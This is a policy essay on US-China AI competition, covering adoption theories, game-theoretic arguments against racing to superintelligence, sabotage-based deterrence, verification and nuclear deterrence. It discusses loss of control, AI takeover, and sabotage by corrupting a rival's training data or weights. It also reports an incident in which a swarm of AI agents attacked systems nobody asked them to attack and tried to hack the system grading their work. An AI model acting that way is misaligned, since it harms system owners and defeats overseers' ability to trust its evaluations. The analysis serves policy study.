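Many analysts think China is already competing on adoption. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as pursuing other lines of progress because of the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. Kyle Chan, an AI expert at Brookings, told the *New York Times* that "China is running a different kind of race" (quoted in Culbreth 2026, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*).

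Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes how Chinese developers, short of compute, release cheap open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A business can adapt such a model to its own needs and run it on its own machines, and nobody can cut off its access. Chinese firms also have strong positions in robots, wireless networks and other devices that bring AI into factories. A government plan called "AI+" aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by about the end of the decade. Rhodium Group calls these targets vague and hard to quantify. China is also still pursuing the frontier. In July 2026 the founder of Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, told staff that artificial general intelligence remained the goal.

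It is much less clear that China actually uses AI more. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* collects surveys by the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research, by the consultancy McKinsey and by Microsoft, along with counts of factory robots:

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, July 2024) | 83% | 65% |
| Organisations using AI (McKinsey, March 2025) | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
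| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, November 2025) | 15.4%, or about 150 million | 26.3%, or about 58 million |
| Factory robots in operation (2024) | 2,027,200 | 393,700 |

The surveys of organisations show mainly whether a firm uses AI at all. A company whose staff draft emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has reorganised its production, and in Ding's theory only the second is likely to gain much. But SAS asked about full implementation too, and found the United States slightly ahead. Microsoft's figures show a clear US lead per person, though China has more users in total. China leads in robots, but it also has many more factory workers, so the gap per worker is smaller. These figures show no general Chinese lead in adoption, and even the newest is a year old.

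Ding thinks the United States is ahead. Using a set of international indicators, he found that China ranked around the top ten for its capacity to innovate but only around fortieth for its capacity to spread technology. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. The one-researcher threshold is deliberately low, because the count is meant to show how many universities could train an average AI engineer. The count predates ChatGPT and may no longer describe China well.

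Curtis (2026), in *Beyond the Frontier*, accepts Ding's theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks China is pulling ahead in the infrastructure that spreads technology through a society, thanks to its five-year plans and the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of ports, railways, power and digital networks abroad. Ding gives most weight to skills and software, while Curtis gives most weight to physical infrastructure. The theory offers no agreed way to weigh these factors, which limits its use for judging who is winning.

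Curtis also counts data centres and electricity among the things adoption needs. Wide use of AI takes many chips, so someone who favours adoption could support a large buildout, but they would judge it more by how much useful work the chips do across the economy than by who trains the most advanced model.

### If AI automates research

The main objection to Ding is that AI may be unlike earlier general-purpose technologies because it can help to improve itself. A simple sum shows why this matters. Suppose a country's gain from AI is the share of its economy that uses AI, multiplied by the gain in output where it is used:

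national gain = share of the economy using AI × gain where it is used

Suppose the leading country's AI models raise output by 30% where firms use them but reach only 20% of its economy, for a national gain of 6%. A rival's older models raise output by only 20% but reach half its economy, so it gains more, 10%. If automated research then improved the leader's models enough to raise output by 300% where firms use them, its national gain would be 60% even with no further adoption. The rival's old models would yield only 20% even if every firm used them.

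Anthropic, in a May 2026 paper on competition with China, argued that military use could also be fast, with a government fielding a new AI capability within weeks. Ding replied in his ChinAI newsletter, in an issue titled *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He describes three OpenAI engineers who set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the environment in which AI agents worked and building feedback loops to monitor them. Ding argues that if a small team at a leading laboratory had to reorganise this much, a whole economy or army will need a long time to adapt.

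His reply is convincing about the economy but much less so about the laboratories. For AI to compound a lead in research, it only has to change the work of a few companies, which already use their models for part of that work. The OpenAI team also adapted within a single project, whereas factories waited decades to rearrange their machines.

Automation could also weaken Ding's claim that a shortage of ordinary engineers holds adoption back, because capable AI agents could do much of that engineering. The limit would then be the compute to run them. He accepted in the podcast that adopting AI might require different skills. Other obstacles would remain. The captains who resisted radio, for example, were protecting their authority, and more engineers would not have changed their minds.

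Ding said in The New Bazaar that neither his historical approach nor the forecasts of people close to the laboratories was definitely right, and that policy should draw on both. The newsletter is more dismissive, and one reader who admired his book complained in a comment that he had not taken the prospect of very rapid improvement seriously. The history gives good reason to expect slow adoption across an economy, but it offers little evidence about how fast automated research could go, because earlier technologies such as steam engines and dynamos did not design their successors.

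### What this view would fund and what it would cut

Ding would spend more on technical training for large numbers of people. He wants Congress to fully fund the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law best known for subsidising chip factories. He also favours more support for community colleges, internships that industry and universities fund jointly, and more skilled immigration, and he opposes shutting out Chinese students. Curtis would add a public infrastructure fund or bank, which he thinks could quickly unlock about $1 trillion of investment in energy, grids, data centres and similar projects. That would match what China invested through the Belt and Road Initiative in its first decade.

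Ding would mostly cut back restrictions rather than spending. He calls the attempt to keep American AI from leaking to China "Fortress America" and would limit restrictions to a few areas of clear military importance. Export controls encourage China to build its own advanced chips, and if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the harm has time to outgrow the benefit. He also worries that controls that did hold back China's economy could make the country more aggressive. By the same reasoning, the government has little reason to subsidise the largest training runs, since rivals will eventually learn the methods.

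These measures work slowly, although immigration can add engineers within months. A training programme takes years to produce graduates and longer to affect productivity. None of the measures directly lengthens the American lead in frontier models, and looser controls could shorten it. They therefore suit a contest that lasts for decades much better than one that ends by 2030.

Such delays are also a political problem. Drezner points out that even far-sighted politicians have little reason to spend on something whose benefits arrive a generation later. Ding saw this in the CHIPS and Science Act, where funding for chip factories was larger and moved faster than funding for training. He notes that chip companies could lobby for their share, while no organised group pushes for slightly better technical education for everyone.

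## The case against racing to superintelligence

Ding doubts that leading in frontier AI would soon bring a country much power. Opponents of a race to superintelligence often accept that it would, at least for the sake of argument, but they warn that any AI powerful enough to be worth racing for could also start a war, escape its makers' control or end democracy in the country that wins.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) object to the goal of racing to superintelligence more than to the number of chips. They say that keeping a general technological lead over China does not require such a race. Their argument therefore hardly applies to data centres that run ordinary AI services.

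### How a race could defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman begin with the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It would also have to arrive suddenly, because slow progress would give other states time to catch up or interfere.

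On these assumptions, China should regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its survival. It would not want a nuclear war, but it might decide that a limited cyber or conventional missile attack on data centres or chip factories was less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the states that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

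Opponents of such a race consider three ways the United States might avoid a Chinese attack on its project. China might not recognize the stakes, but then the United States would have no Chinese rival to beat. The United States might keep the project secret, but its construction sites and electricity use would probably reveal it. China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better security doesn't help either. China could erase the American lead by stealing the results, and if it couldn't steal them, it would have more reason to attack.

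Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a government would strike first, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. They think a strike would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

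They also describe routes to war that need less foresight from governments. A race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt weaker nuclear states to automate launches, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely this is, but they argue that the assumptions behind the race make it more likely and more dangerous. A system able to defeat every army would be the worst one to lose control of. If an AI improved fast enough to leave every rival behind, its makers would have little time to test their controls.

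In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. They fear that officials in a race for superintelligence might tolerate a risk of 10% or more.

Winning the race would also be dangerous, because whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or a few officials, would have an overwhelming advantage over other Americans and foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier. The public would have little say in the project because it would have to be fast and secret. Aschenbrenner's fear of a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow applies here too, and he relies on American institutions to prevent it.

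Rendall and colleagues add that the United States might race and lose. Its large advantage in compute makes that less likely for now.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A supporter of racing can accept all these dangers and still say that the United States must race too, because China will race regardless of what Washington does. Whether this is right depends on how each country ranks the possible outcomes.

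In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the result for the United States and the second is the result for China. Higher is better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these numbers to represent the racers' view, which is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

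If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Trust doesn't help, because a government that was certain its rival would hold back would still do better by racing.

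Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence turn the situation into a trust dilemma, with numbers like these:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that races alone now gets a payoff of only 2, because it still risks war, loss of control and dictatorship. If the United States expects China to hold back, it should hold back too, because it then gets 10 instead of 2. If it expects China to race, it should race, because it then gets 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it alone. A mutual race is stable for the same reason, so two countries that both want restraint can still end up racing if they distrust each other.

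The numbers also show how much trust is enough. Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will hold back:

result of holding back = 10p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p

result of racing = 2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p

Holding back is better when p is above one-ninth, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore argue that an agreement could work even if verification is far from perfect.

But this result depends heavily on the payoff of zero for a country that holds back alone. That is only slightly worse than their payoff for a mutual race, although they also assume that states see being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. If holding back alone is instead worth −10, the United States needs to be 58% confident in Chinese restraint, and at −100 it needs to be 93% confident. The situation is still a trust dilemma, but it demands much better verification.

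Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a rational government builds superintelligence. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the government does not, and it considers both outcomes equally bad. To change the government's decision, an agreement would have to lower the chance of China building one to below 10%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead start from the payoff table used to argue for racing and change it in two steps. They first lower the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 to account for five risks: misaligned AI seizing power, people misusing obedient AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions ending in social collapse, and people gradually handing decisions over to machines. Technical work on making AI do what its makers intend addresses only the first risk. A race also hampers that work, because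 if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them.

They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because theft or sabotage could wipe out a lead and even a real lead might not be decisive. They conclude that, with these numbers, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in a narrow sense. If China holds back, the United States now gets 3 whether it races or not. If China races, the United States still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a cautious government would still race. The argument therefore needs two further claims they make, that American restraint would make China less likely to race and that cooperation has benefits of its own, such as joint safety research. They take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race.

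### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe must be before stopping is in a state's own interest. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% chance that its victory ends in catastrophe, or pauses to make its AI safe. A pause slows a state down but does not take it out of the contest. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states C. If its rival pauses, a state does better by pausing too when

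C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × P − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1 (winner takes all). P is the probability that the rival would win if both paused, and σ measures how uncertain the result is for a given gap in capability.

For two evenly matched states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formula gives a threshold of about 1.6. Both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is between 1.6 and about 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

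Suppose that, in this model, the leader would win 90% of the time if both sides paused. The leader is then willing to pause once C reaches about 1, even if its rival keeps racing. But the follower will not pause until C reaches about 3.7, and between those values it cuts corners to overtake the leader, which has slowed down. A bigger American lead in compute could therefore make the United States more willing to pause and China less willing.

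Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite expert letters, new safety institutes and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This evidence shows little about how leaders in either capital weigh the risk against what they could gain, and Roussel and colleagues accept that the room for a moratorium now looks limited.

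### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They also reject a race for dominance, but they expect fear to prevent it more reliably than trust. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, fearing either that it would succeed or that the state would lose control of the AI, and that no state would try because all would know this. The three call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in it.

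Sabotage could begin covertly, with spies reading developers' messages and hackers or insiders then corrupting the training data or weights to make the finished model perform poorly. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling systems or nearby power plants. Missile strikes on the data centre would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise describes mutual threats of sabotage as a possible default between states.

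This kind of deterrence works only while giant data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues write that no above-ground site can currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They advise governments to agree not to fortify their sites, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend building the sites far from cities and allowing inspections, so that a rival could tell a consumer service from a bid for superintelligence.

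On this view, the largest American data-center campuses can make the country richer but cannot safely make it dominant. The view also conflicts with the Carnegie proposal to spread compute among allies, because a dispersed network is harder to destroy, which weakens the threat of sabotage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI may help developers fix software flaws and watch for spies until hacking and covert sabotage no longer work. That would leave only the most dangerous threat, a missile strike on a nuclear-armed country. The threat deters only if a government would really carry it out, and in that case a mistake about what was happening inside one building could start a nuclear war. Such mistakes are easy to imagine because no one has agreed how much AI progress counts as a bid for dominance, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable.

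Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence might gain time, since racing also risks escalation. They expect deterrence to work only temporarily, because better algorithms will eventually let developers surpass today's most advanced models without giant data centres.

### Proposals to slow down

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began asking to slow the race. On 28 July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo explains that such tools would let the US and China slow down without naively trusting each other.

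In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build its successors (Amodei, 2026). He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

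His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, the United States would try to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. One suggestion is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

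Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He accepts much of the case for an American lead but wants development to go more slowly. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could allow an extra year or two for safety work without giving up the lead, but that works only if China also slows down or depends on copying American progress. If Chinese developers kept going, a single 90-day wait could use up much of a lead that is only months long by most measures.

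So far companies have accepted only voluntary measures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in September that the president and six AI companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for example by supporting rules that large companies can afford but newcomers can't. Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, has a similar suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. These are good reasons for someone other than Anthropic to write the rules, but they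 do not show that a slower pace would be less safe.

### Verification and breakout

Supporters of racing, including Aschenbrenner, reply that an early agreement with China would not last. Hendrycks and colleagues do not favour a race, but they are just as dismissive of a voluntary moratorium. Armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own.

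An agreement would also have to withstand breakout, in which a country that has kept the means to resume development suddenly rushes ahead. Breakout is easy with data centres because the same chips can serve customers and train models. A government could use its chips for permitted work, then switch them to training and finish a large run within weeks, before other countries had agreed on a response.

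Katzke and Futerman reply by citing research on why arms control is rare. Inspectors need to see enough to confirm compliance, but a state will refuse inspections that would also reveal its other military secrets. Agreements are therefore easiest when the banned technology looks different from civilian technology and the rest of the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can detect during construction. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring features built into chips could provide further evidence.

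They concede that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less compute. Both changes are under way. Satellites would reveal little about what existing chips were doing, so the reply addresses secret construction better than it addresses breakout. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting AI systems inspect code on site and report only whether it complies, but they call this speculative.

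Some cooperation needs no verification. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, since no country gains if a rival loses control of its systems.

### Is China racing?

How much an agreement could achieve depends partly on whether China's leaders are already trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that they are, and quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also links American policymakers and think tanks in particular to the belief that the first to reach AGI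 wins.

Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying for a race and that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Washington has even allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

The Chinese government's "AI+" plan sets targets for AI adoption, but Zhipu's founder has committed to AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute used Wu's announcement to argue that a unilateral American moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage, though the announcement is evidence of Alibaba's goals rather than government policy.

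Chinese state media and commentators do talk about AI as a contest. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries in July. Those partnerships have more to do with influence abroad than with superintelligence.

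The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* urges both governments to use the talks to define urgent safety concerns and share research. Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful, but a government racing to superintelligence might want one too.

All of this evidence is public, and China's chip shortage makes it harder to interpret. The small scale of China's data centres could mean that Beijing has chosen not to race, or that it wants to but export controls have prevented it. American restraint might keep Beijing out of a race in the first case, but would give it time to catch up in the second. If Beijing began pooling its companies' scarce chips in a secret national project, the second explanation would become much more likely.

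## Whether a lead of months brings a decisive military advantage

Supporters of a race to superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. He thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough if AI improves explosively. The American lead is a matter of months, so his claim about months matters more for policy today.

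### From a better model to a usable weapon

For a short lead to become military dominance, the leading country has to complete five steps:

1. Its AI gains an ability that matters in war and that the rival's AI lacks.
2. Its engineers, or the AI itself, turn that ability into a working weapon or cyber operation.
3. Its factories produce the weapon in quantity.
4. Its armed forces test the weapon, train with it and change their plans to suit it.
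5. Its government uses the weapon, or credibly threatens to, while the rival has neither the same weapon nor a defence against it.

The first step can be quick, since a large training run takes only weeks. History suggests the next three take years. The Manhattan Project needed about three years to produce a bomb, with priority access to American scientific and industrial resources. Britain took about four years to build up mass production of aircraft, and the US Navy took about fifteen to adopt radio. Anthropic's estimate that a government could field a new AI capability within weeks is plausible for software that runs on computers an army already has, but not for new hardware. As for the rival's response, the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima, with the help of stolen designs.

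Cyber operations are much faster because they need no factory. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a method for making the digital signatures that prove who sent a message or software update. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack, which effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They could react that fast because nobody was using it yet. Replacing a signature scheme already built into weapons and satellites would take far longer.

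A simple sum shows how these times combine:

months of sole advantage = month the rival can match or counter the weapon − month the leader's weapon is ready

Suppose the leader needs 36 months to turn a new AI ability into a usable weapon, and the rival's AI gains the same ability six months after the leader's. If the rival then works at the same speed, its weapon is ready in month 42, and the leader is the only one with the weapon for six months. But if the rival notices the programme in month 12 and can build a defence in 18 months, the defence is ready in month 30, six months before the leader's weapon.

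If AI makes every step ten times faster, the leader's weapon is ready in under four months. The rival's still follows only six months later, but the rival no longer has time to prepare a defence by ordinary means.

A lead of months can bring a decisive military advantage only if design, production and training all speed up. If each takes a year, making design alone ten times faster cuts the total from 36 months to only about 25. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to speed up production too, but someone has to build the first ones at ordinary speed.

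### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and by his account the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the coalition's victory to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

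In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) agrees that the result was extraordinary but disputes that technology alone explains it. He counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, a loss rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War. Yet about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 were in divisions that fought back. The US Marines mostly used 1960s tanks without thermal sights and still lost fewer tanks than the Army did with its newest model. In mock battles in the Mojave Desert, Army units with the newest model almost always lost to a well-drilled force simulating Soviet-built T-72s. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press likewise concluded from the ground campaign that air power was "neither sufficient nor necessary" to defeat Iraq.

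Biddle argues that advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging. Iraq's elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed where the tanks were on the flat desert, and American shells went straight through the sand. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force of the attack, so many crews were probably outside their vehicles when it began.

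Biddle tested this with computer simulations of one battle, 73 Easting, in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed a Republican Guard brigade. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army ran the battle again with different equipment and different mistakes:

| Simulated change | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None: the battle roughly as it happened | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive a warning | Almost 50 |
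| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but do not dig in | About 2 |
| Americans lack thermal sights and air supremacy | 40 |
| American formation is strung out, as in a poorly trained unit | More than 25 |

The simulations undermine the simple version of the analogy, because the same technological lead produced either a rout or a bloody fight depending on how well each side fought. But they don't show that technology is unimportant, since correcting only one of the two Iraqi errors hardly helped. A defender facing much better weapons has to make almost no mistakes. The simulations also cover just one battle, on open desert that suited long-range sights.

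AI might supply skill as well as weapons, for example by planning attacks or piloting aircraft. That would help a country that leads in AI but has inexperienced forces, but it would help the defender too. A model six months behind the world's best would be good enough to help Chinese officers catch mistakes as basic as the Republican Guard's.

The Gulf War is therefore reasonable evidence that a gap of decades can be decisive against a badly led army, but it provides little evidence about a gap of months. The coalition also fought with weapons it had already built and practised with, against a country that had no nuclear weapons.

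### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

A nuclear-armed state can deter an attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, which is called second-strike capability. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that fear of retaliation has long made it hard for states to coerce nuclear-armed rivals.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar possibilities, including a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can't hide. They also mention "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without upsetting nuclear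 deterrence.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost has protected deterrence more than physical limits have. To disarm a rival, an attacker must stop it from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos almost at once, and intercept any missiles that survive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side intercepting missiles runs out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader in AI could then afford satellites that detect submarines by radar and laser, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

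His figures don't quite support the conclusion. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and decoys could still make defence cost more than attack. A tenfold saving is also optimistic. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and components, which he expects because much of the price of a specialised part pays for design and testing.

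The political scientist James Fearon thinks that even a state with superintelligence would struggle to escape nuclear retaliation. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. His essay is in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND.

An example shows how demanding this is. Suppose an attacker must destroy 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and each attack independently has a 99% chance of success:

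chance of destroying all 110 = 0.99^110 ≈ 33%

To be 99% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need each attack to succeed about 99.99% of the time. In practice, the failures would not be independent, because one fault in a shared sensor network could spoil many attacks at once.

Fearon also lists ways for the weaker state to respond. It could deploy decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and give its crews printed codes. It could keep submarines in a large lake, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters, or use missiles that change course at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by a smuggler or an underwater drone. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

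Some of these measures are quick, but others take years, and hiding bombs in a rival's cities would itself be extremely dangerous. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic defence systems generally take so long to modify that a state might not be able to keep up if AI greatly accelerated science. This delay is the most serious weakness in Fearon's reply, because a countermeasure only works if it is ready in time.

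Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to find, and the newest technical assessment supports Fearon. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies that people expect to expose submarines and found that only AI processing of passive sonar (listening for a submarine's own noise) can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades, which counts against Pimpale's argument about satellites. Stefanick (2025) notes that American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, so hunting them would cost enormous sums with very uncertain results. Warmer seas may also help them hide, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that the range of underwater acoustic detection is shrinking in most of the areas it covered.

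Others expect faster change. David Stupples, writing for City St George's, a London university, predicts that networks of AI-guided machines will make even the quietest submarines harder to hide. He thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that an AI system could cut a submarine's chance of survival to 5%. But analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, say achieving this would take several layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on the target's signature. According to the German broadcaster DW, the developers hope to build the network of drones and underwater robots in future versions.

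Land-based forces are more exposed. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* points to Israel's success in reducing Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, and to Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. It concludes that China's near-term nuclear forces are much more vulnerable than its warhead count suggests, because China has concentrated on silo-based missiles. The two cases show that an attacker can destroy many launchers without superintelligence, but not that it can destroy all of them, and a nuclear power could kill millions with the few that survive.

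Deterrence could become less stable long before any state could carry out a disarming strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the impression of such a capability might be enough to undermine deterrence, and SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that Chinese experts already worry about AI weakening it. A state that feared losing its weapons to such a strike might fire them early in a crisis. That risk endangers the country ahead in AI too, and does not give it the power to dictate terms.

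### What AI has changed by late 2026

The clearest demonstrated effects are in cyber operations. AI can find flaws that experts missed, as it did in HAWK, and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face showed that a swarm of agents can attack real systems. The use of AI to disable a whole army's networks is still only a forecast. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* imagines a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and shuts down enemy command systems. To use one, an attacker would need hidden access to many separate networks and have to strike before the other side found and closed the gaps, perhaps with AI of its own.

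Fearon accepts that a state could gain a great deal in conventional war, at least for a short time, if it could remove intruders from its own networks and disable its enemy's networks. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. If both sides can break into each other's systems, he thinks the effect might slightly favor peace, because neither could trust its own equipment to work in a war.

Cheap technology has so far helped weaker forces as well as strong ones on the battlefield. Scharre (2026) calls the conflict with Iran America's first experience of a new era, in which affordable drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups do more damage than their size would suggest. He does not expect the United States to have the kind of lead in drones and AI that it once had in stealth and precision weapons. Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and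 Ukraine hold off Russian advances. Those gains came from fielding many drones and learning to use them.

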